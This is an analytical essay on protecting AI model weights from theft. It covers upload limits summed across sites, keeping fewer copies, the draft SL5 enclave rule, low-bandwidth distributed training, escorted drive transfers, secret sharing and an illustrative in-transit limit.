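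Sometimes a customer wants the weights on its own machines. OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos in New Mexico. Venado is on a classified network with no outside connection, so nobody could download the model to it. *The classified frontier* (2026), a newsletter article, reports that an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with the weights of o3 in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security officers. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that o3 was running.

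All of these transfers are authorised, and most are far too large to pass through an outbound limit tight enough to protect the model. The company therefore needs separate rules for them.

### Adding up the limits at several sites

A company with ten sites might cap each at 10 GB a day, so that stealing a 1 TB model from any one of them takes 100 days. But a thief who has broken into all ten can take a different tenth of the file from each and have the whole model in ten days. If the sites have limits B₁ to Bₙ, stealing a model of size S takes

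T = S / (B₁ + B₂ + … + Bₙ)

To get the 100 days back, the company has to limit total uploads to 10 GB a day, or 1 GB per site. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* describes the cap as a limit on the total data uploaded from all the servers that run the model. That total also has to include uploads from any cloud partner's sites. Opening an eleventh site with its own 1 GB limit would shorten the theft to 91 days, even though no existing limit had changed.

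Equal shares are inconvenient, because a busy site will reach its limit while a quiet one has spare capacity. The company could instead keep a shared count and let any site draw on it, much as pharmacies share a sales log. But software has to keep that count, and a thief with administrator access might change it. A compromise is to enforce 3 GB a day at each site in hardware and 10 GB a day overall in software. If the thief disables the shared count, he can take 30 GB a day across all the sites, and the theft takes 33 days.

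If ten sites all run the same software under the same administrators, a thief could get into all of them with one stolen password or one software flaw.

### Keeping fewer copies

The simplest way to reduce the total is to keep the weights in fewer places. RAND's 2024 report advised companies to hold all copies on a limited number of closely monitored systems. Fewer copies also give thieves fewer targets. If each site has a 1% chance of theft in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft is 9.6% with ten sites and 3% with three.

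How hard it is to keep fewer copies depends on how the company uses the model. A company that serves the public may need dozens of sites to have enough chips, but it could keep its most dangerous model at two or three of them and serve most requests with weaker models elsewhere. Old versions and forgotten backups are easier to give up. A backup needs no network connection, and one or two encrypted copies in separate vaults protect against a fire about as well as ten.

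### The rule for Weight Enclaves

The draft SL5 standard allows a company to have several Weight Enclaves, but each must fit inside one facility, and no network link may directly connect two of them. The standard requires any transfer above an enclave's outbound limit to go on encrypted physical media, such as a drive.

With a limit of 10 GB a day, sending a 1 TB model to a second enclave over the network would take 100 days, by which time the company might have a better model. A courier could deliver it in a day. The limit is a modest inconvenience for a company that only needs to send out a finished model every few months. It is much harder on a company that wants to train one model in two enclaves, because the enclaves have to exchange data throughout training.

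Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across sites may be infeasible under the rule. In one approach they suggest but call speculative, the company would train by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and couriers would carry the accumulated changes between sites on drives once a day.

They also leave open whether the ban on links is necessary. The draft already allows long-distance connections elsewhere on the isolated network, provided that each has at least two encryption devices from different suppliers in series. They don't know whether even several such devices can protect a long-distance link against the most capable state attackers. If not, they write, the requirement for physical media "would significantly constrain or preclude geographically distributed training". They ask readers for evidence on the security of such links, and for ways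 to train across distant sites using physical drives if the ban stays.

Encryption stops someone from reading the traffic on the cable, but a fast link still makes two enclaves effectively one. A thief who had broken into the first could send its weights to the second at full speed and try to get them out through whichever site is less well guarded.

### Training with less traffic between sites

The rule would be less of a burden if sites could train together while exchanging very little data. In ordinary training, each group of chips processes different text, works out how the weights should change, and shares that result with the other groups after every step. DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, lets each group take many steps alone before the groups combine their changes.

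*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) calculates how fast a link is needed to train a model across data centres. For a model with 5 billion weights trained in two data centres, with each step taking five seconds, ordinary training needed 21 Gbit/s to keep the chips busy 90% of the time. Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.34 Gbit/s, or 0.08 Gbit/s if the sites rounded their changes to four bits per weight.

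The team also trained a model with 12 billion weights on eight groups of chips spread across the United States. Training ran about as fast as with all the chips in one data centre, while ordinary training over the same distances was more than ten times slower. The team calls that comparison somewhat contrived because it had reserved no extra network capacity.

These are large savings, but the links are still faster than a limit meant to stop theft would allow. At 0.08 Gbit/s, a link carries about 860 GB a day. The example model is only 10 GB, so a thief could send it over that link in 17 minutes.

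#### How often sites can afford to exchange updates

Sites can compress their updates much further. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a project, open to anyone, that rewarded participants for helping to train a 72-billion-weight model over the internet. Each participant sent only the largest changes within each small block of weights, rounded them heavily, and saved the remainder to add to the next update. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that this made the updates 146 times smaller with negligible loss of quality. A full update at four bytes per weight would be 288 GB, so the compressed one is about 2 GB. The model itself fills 144 GB at two bytes per weight, which is 73 times the size of the compressed update.

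This ratio determines how well an outbound limit can protect a model during training. Call the ratio r, and suppose that each of M sites sends n updates a day. The limits must then let at least nM updates out each day, which together are nM/r times the size of the model. A thief who uses all of that capacity needs

T = r / (nM)

days. The size of the model cancels out, so a larger model gives no extra protection here. The table uses Covenant's ratio of 73.

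| How often each site sends an update | Time to steal the model, two sites | Time to steal the model, ten sites |
|---|---|---|
| Once a week | 256 days | 51 days |
| Once a day | 37 days | 7 days |
| Once an hour | 1.5 days | 7 hours |
| Every ten minutes | 6 hours | 1.2 hours |

Two enclaves that exchanged updates once a week could therefore have a useful limit, and exchanging them daily might be acceptable for a company that would notice a break-in within a month. Ten sites could exchange updates only about once every two weeks if the theft is to take 100 days.

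It is uncertain whether a model can train well with such rare exchanges. Rahman, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, simulates large training runs under difficult conditions, and his model includes a penalty for the number of steps H between exchanges. The share of useful work that remains is

1 − α log₁₀(H)

where α is about 0.05 for a model with 250 billion weights. If each step took 30 seconds, a daily exchange would mean H = 2,880, and the formula gives 83%. Losing 17% of the computing power would be a tolerable price for better security. But the runs Rahman simulates exchange updates every 3 to 19 steps, so this stretches his formula more than a hundredfold. Sites that train alone for a whole day may drift too far apart for their changes to combine well.

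Rahman is concerned with regulation rather than the protection of weights, and asks whether a developer could avoid it by spreading a large training run over many small clusters. In his simulation, ordinary internet connections of 100 Mbit/s roughly triple the cost of a run at the European Union's threshold for the most capable models, which a rich developer could still afford. Rahman's field considers 100 Mbit/s very slow, but a thief could take a 1 TB model over such a link in 22 hours.

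The exchanges also come in bursts. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) points out that in the original method each exchange is large and pauses training until it finishes. At 10 GB a day, even Covenant's 2 GB takes almost five hours to send, so the sites would have to keep training during the transfer, which newer versions of DiLoCo allow.

A site that drops out for a long time is a bigger problem. According to Douillard and colleagues, it needs a recent copy of the weights and the optimiser state (running averages that guide the training), which together are three times the size of the weights. For a 1 TB model, that is 3 TB of data, which would take 300 days to send at 10 GB a day. Under the SL5 rule, the data would have to travel on a drive. The researchers also want to use spare chips at distant sites whenever they become available, which would mean keeping more copies rather than fewer.

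#### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs less traffic, partly because each step changes the weights only a little. One set of machines adjusts the weights, and another, which needs frequent updates, runs the latest version to produce new attempts at the task. In one run across several sites, sending a 62 GB model took an average of 14 minutes.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of the weights are unchanged after each training step when rounded to the precision used to run the model. A weight's rounded value changes only if the weight moves by roughly 1/256 of its size. A weight of 0.01 has to move by about 0.00004, but a typical step moves it by about 0.000003. The training machines keep the unrounded weights, so small changes add up and eventually change the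 rounded values.

The sender can therefore transmit only the rounded weights that changed, and the receiver can rebuild the new version exactly. For a model with 7 billion weights, this cut each transfer from 14 GB to 140 MB. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reduction of about 100-fold.

However, the saving shrinks when the sites exchange updates less often. Miahi and Belilovsky cite earlier work in which whole reinforcement learning runs changed 5% to 30% of the weights. If a day's training changes 10%, the daily update is at least a tenth the size of the model. A limit that allows this update would also let a thief take the whole model within ten days. A company can avoid this problem by keeping both sets of machines in one enclave, so that the traffic between them never reaches the limiter.

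### Carrying a whole model on a drive

Moving a complete model on one drive is an abrupt transfer, because a single theft yields the target quantity. An outbound limit may make stealing the same model over the network take 100 days, but it has no effect on a drive carried by courier. A reviewer of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) praised upload limits because they can slow thieves enough that they must attempt a physical attack. Drives in transit are an obvious target for such an attack, and their protection depends on the encryption key, the escort and the record of arrival.

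An encrypted drive can't be read without its key, so the key should never travel with the drive. A careful company would send the drive first, have the recipient check the seals and confirm its arrival, and only then release the key directly into protected hardware at the destination. Once the receiving staff had stored the weights under a new key, both sites would destroy the old one so that nobody could open a copy made in transit.

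The escort has to prevent copying as well as theft. At 1 GB a second, someone can copy a 1 TB drive in 17 minutes, so a short stop with the case out of sight gives them enough time. In the rooms that contain the isolated network, the SL5 draft requires two people with the highest clearance to be present at all times and to escort everyone else, but for the journey it specifies only "appropriate physical safeguards". The NRC's rules for nuclear shipments are much more specific.

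The arrival record is worth keeping because it shows when a drive is missing, so the company can withhold the key and stop sending more drives. It can't show whether someone copied a drive.

Frequent deliveries raise the risk of theft. If ten sites each sent out one drive a day, couriers would make 3,650 trips a year. Even if thieves stole only one drive in every 10,000 trips, the chance of losing at least one in a year would be about 31%. The company would probably accept that risk for drives that held encrypted updates, but less readily if each drive held the whole model.

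### Dividing the weights

A company can also store or send a model in parts, so that stealing one drive or compromising one site does not give a thief the whole model. The simplest way is to cut the file into plain shards. A thief who steals one of five shards gets a fifth of the weights. One shard will not run as a model, but it may still show a competitor how the model works, and a thief with four might be able to train a replacement for the fifth. If the company loses a shard and has no spare, it loses that part of the model.

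Encrypting the file and dividing the key gives better protection. Adi Shamir, a cryptographer, published the standard way to divide a key in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The company picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as

y = 7 + 3x

and gives each person one point on it, (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two points fix the line and so reveal the 7. A single point leaves every starting value possible, since a line through it can cross the axis anywhere. To require k people instead of two, the company uses a random curve with k − 1 powers of x. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that fewer than k points reveal nothing at all.

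The shares are tiny because the key is only 32 bytes long. The SL5 draft suggests dividing keys among people as one way to enforce its requirement that two people authorise important operations on weights. But anyone who sees the assembled key even once can write it down or send it out without exceeding any outbound limit. If the company lets the encrypted file leave freely because it is unreadable, the size of the weights no longer slows a thief, who needs to sneak out only the key. Encrypted weights should therefore count towards a limit just as unencrypted ones do.

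Full secret sharing applies Shamir's method to the whole weights file instead of the key. Each share is then as large as the model, and fewer than k shares reveal nothing, however much computing power the thief has. The table compares the methods for a 1 TB model at five sites, each with an outbound limit of 10 GB a day. For methods with a threshold, any three of the five sites are enough to recover the model.

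| What each site holds | Total storage | What a thief gets from one site | Shortest theft if all five sites are compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full copy, unencrypted | 5 TB | The whole model, in 100 days | 20 days |
| One plain shard | 1 TB | A fifth of the weights | 20 days |
| An encrypted copy and a share of the key | 5 TB | A file that nobody can read without the key | 20 days |
| A full secret share | 5 TB | Nothing | 60 days |

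Full secret sharing is the only one of the four methods that eases the problem of limits adding up across sites. The thief has to take 3 TB instead of 1 TB, so spreading the theft over many sites saves less time. If recovery required all five shares, the theft would take the full 100 days. But the company must also collect at least 3 TB whenever it uses the model, so the method suits backups better than copies in daily use.

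### Running the model brings the parts together

All of these methods protect the weights only until someone runs the model. Chips can't ordinarily calculate with encrypted weights or separate secret shares, so the company has to assemble and decrypt the weights first, which exposes them to a thief who controls the machines running the model.

One answer is confidential computing, in which the chip decrypts the weights only inside its own protected memory. The chip first sends a signed record that identifies it and the software it is running, and the key holder releases the decryption key only if that record is correct. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out design principles for such a service, which can protect customers' data, the weights or both.

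Thiergart and colleagues consider current chips inadequate for their standard. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, memory protection depends partly on the host computer's main processor. Chip makers also don't claim to protect against attackers with physical access. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations in a way that leaks the weights.

The parts could also stay at separate sites permanently. One site could hold the first half of the model's layers and send its intermediate results to a second site, which holds the rest. Rahman's simulation includes training runs of this kind, and *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) describes compressing the intermediate results so that links of 100 Mbit/s to 1 Gbit/s are enough. The paper's main results come from a model with only 512 million weights.

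Traffic between sites is also the obstacle to running a finished model that is split between them. With a model like DeepSeek-V3, the first site would have to pass on about 14 KB per token. A limit of 10 GB a day would allow about 700,000 tokens, which might be enough for a small research team. The same limit would allow 2.5 billion tokens of plain text. Cryptographers can also calculate directly on secret shares, but for large models this takes far more computing and communication than running the model normally.

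### An illustrative in-transit limit for weights

No regulator or standard has limited how much of a model's weights may be in transit at one time, the way the NRC does for nuclear material. The following draft is only an illustration and assumes that the smallest copy of the model worth stealing is 1 TB. It distinguishes ordinary protection (an encrypted link or an unescorted courier) from full protection (an escorted drive whose key travels separately).

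- All transfers of the model under ordinary protection at the same moment must total less than 1 TB.
- The total includes whole or partial weights files, encrypted or not, as well as training updates and optimiser state. It covers every site that the company or its partners use.
- The sender logs the version, part, size, route and time of each transfer. A transfer counts towards the total until the recipient confirms its arrival.
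- As an exception, the company may send any amount under full protection, and that amount doesn't count.

The company could apply the limit to more than weights. *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), a draft circulated among internet engineers, argues that a model's internal representations, diagnostic data and repeated detailed outputs also need protection. These are harder to count, because a gigabyte of them doesn't correspond to any fixed share of the model.

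Suppose the company wants to send the model in three parts of 400, 400 and 200 GB. The first two can go together. The third would bring the total to exactly 1 TB, so it has to either wait until one of the others arrives or travel under full protection.

#### Copying

This draft does not protect against a thief who copies the data. The thief could copy the first two parts in transit and let them arrive on time. The company would then send the third part, and the thief could copy that too and have the whole model.

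Confirming arrival therefore can't reduce the total. The company has to count everything it has ever sent under ordinary protection, so the in-transit limit becomes a limit on the running total. It needs to count each part only once, though, because a thief who copies the same part again gets nothing new. In the example, the two 400 GB parts could go to any number of sites under ordinary protection, as long as the 200 GB part always had full protection. A thief who copied all the ordinary traffic would get 80% of the weights. If tests showed that someone could rebuild a useful model from that much, the company would have to lower the threshold.

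#### Retained shards

The running total covers what thieves could collect in transit, but recipients may also keep what they receive. Suppose a cloud partner stores the first shard in January, deletes it in February to make room for the second, and continues until it has held them all. If someone there secretly kept a copy of each one, the partner would have the whole model. The company can't verify that a recipient has deleted every copy, so it should also log a total for each recipient and treat any site that has ever held all the parts as if it still did.

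With a divided key, the company can make old shares useless by choosing a new random line that crosses the axis at the same point. If the line becomes y = 7 + 5x, the second person's point changes to (2, 17). A thief who combines it with the first person's old point, (1, 10), gets a line that crosses the axis at 3 instead of 7. Changing the line protects the key only if the thief didn't already have enough old shares to recover it. Renewing a key's shares means sending a few bytes, but renewing full secret shares of a 1 TB model would mean moving terabytes between sites.

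#### Successive versions

A thief who already has an old version of a model needs only the changes to reconstruct the new one. If 1% of the weights in a 1 TB model change, the update is about 15 GB, so a 1 TB limit gives no protection. If the company suspects that an old version has leaked, it should send all later updates under full protection.

If each version had its own allowance, a thief could also combine parts of different versions. The company might guard the third part of one version and the first part of the next, and the thief could take each missing part from the other version. The combined model would probably still work if few weights had changed. The company can prevent this by guarding the same part of every version and starting a new count only when it trains a model from scratch.

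A lifetime count would make continuous training across sites difficult. Sites that together sent 10 GB of updates a day under ordinary protection would use up the 1 TB allowance in 100 days, and after that every update would have to travel on an escorted drive.
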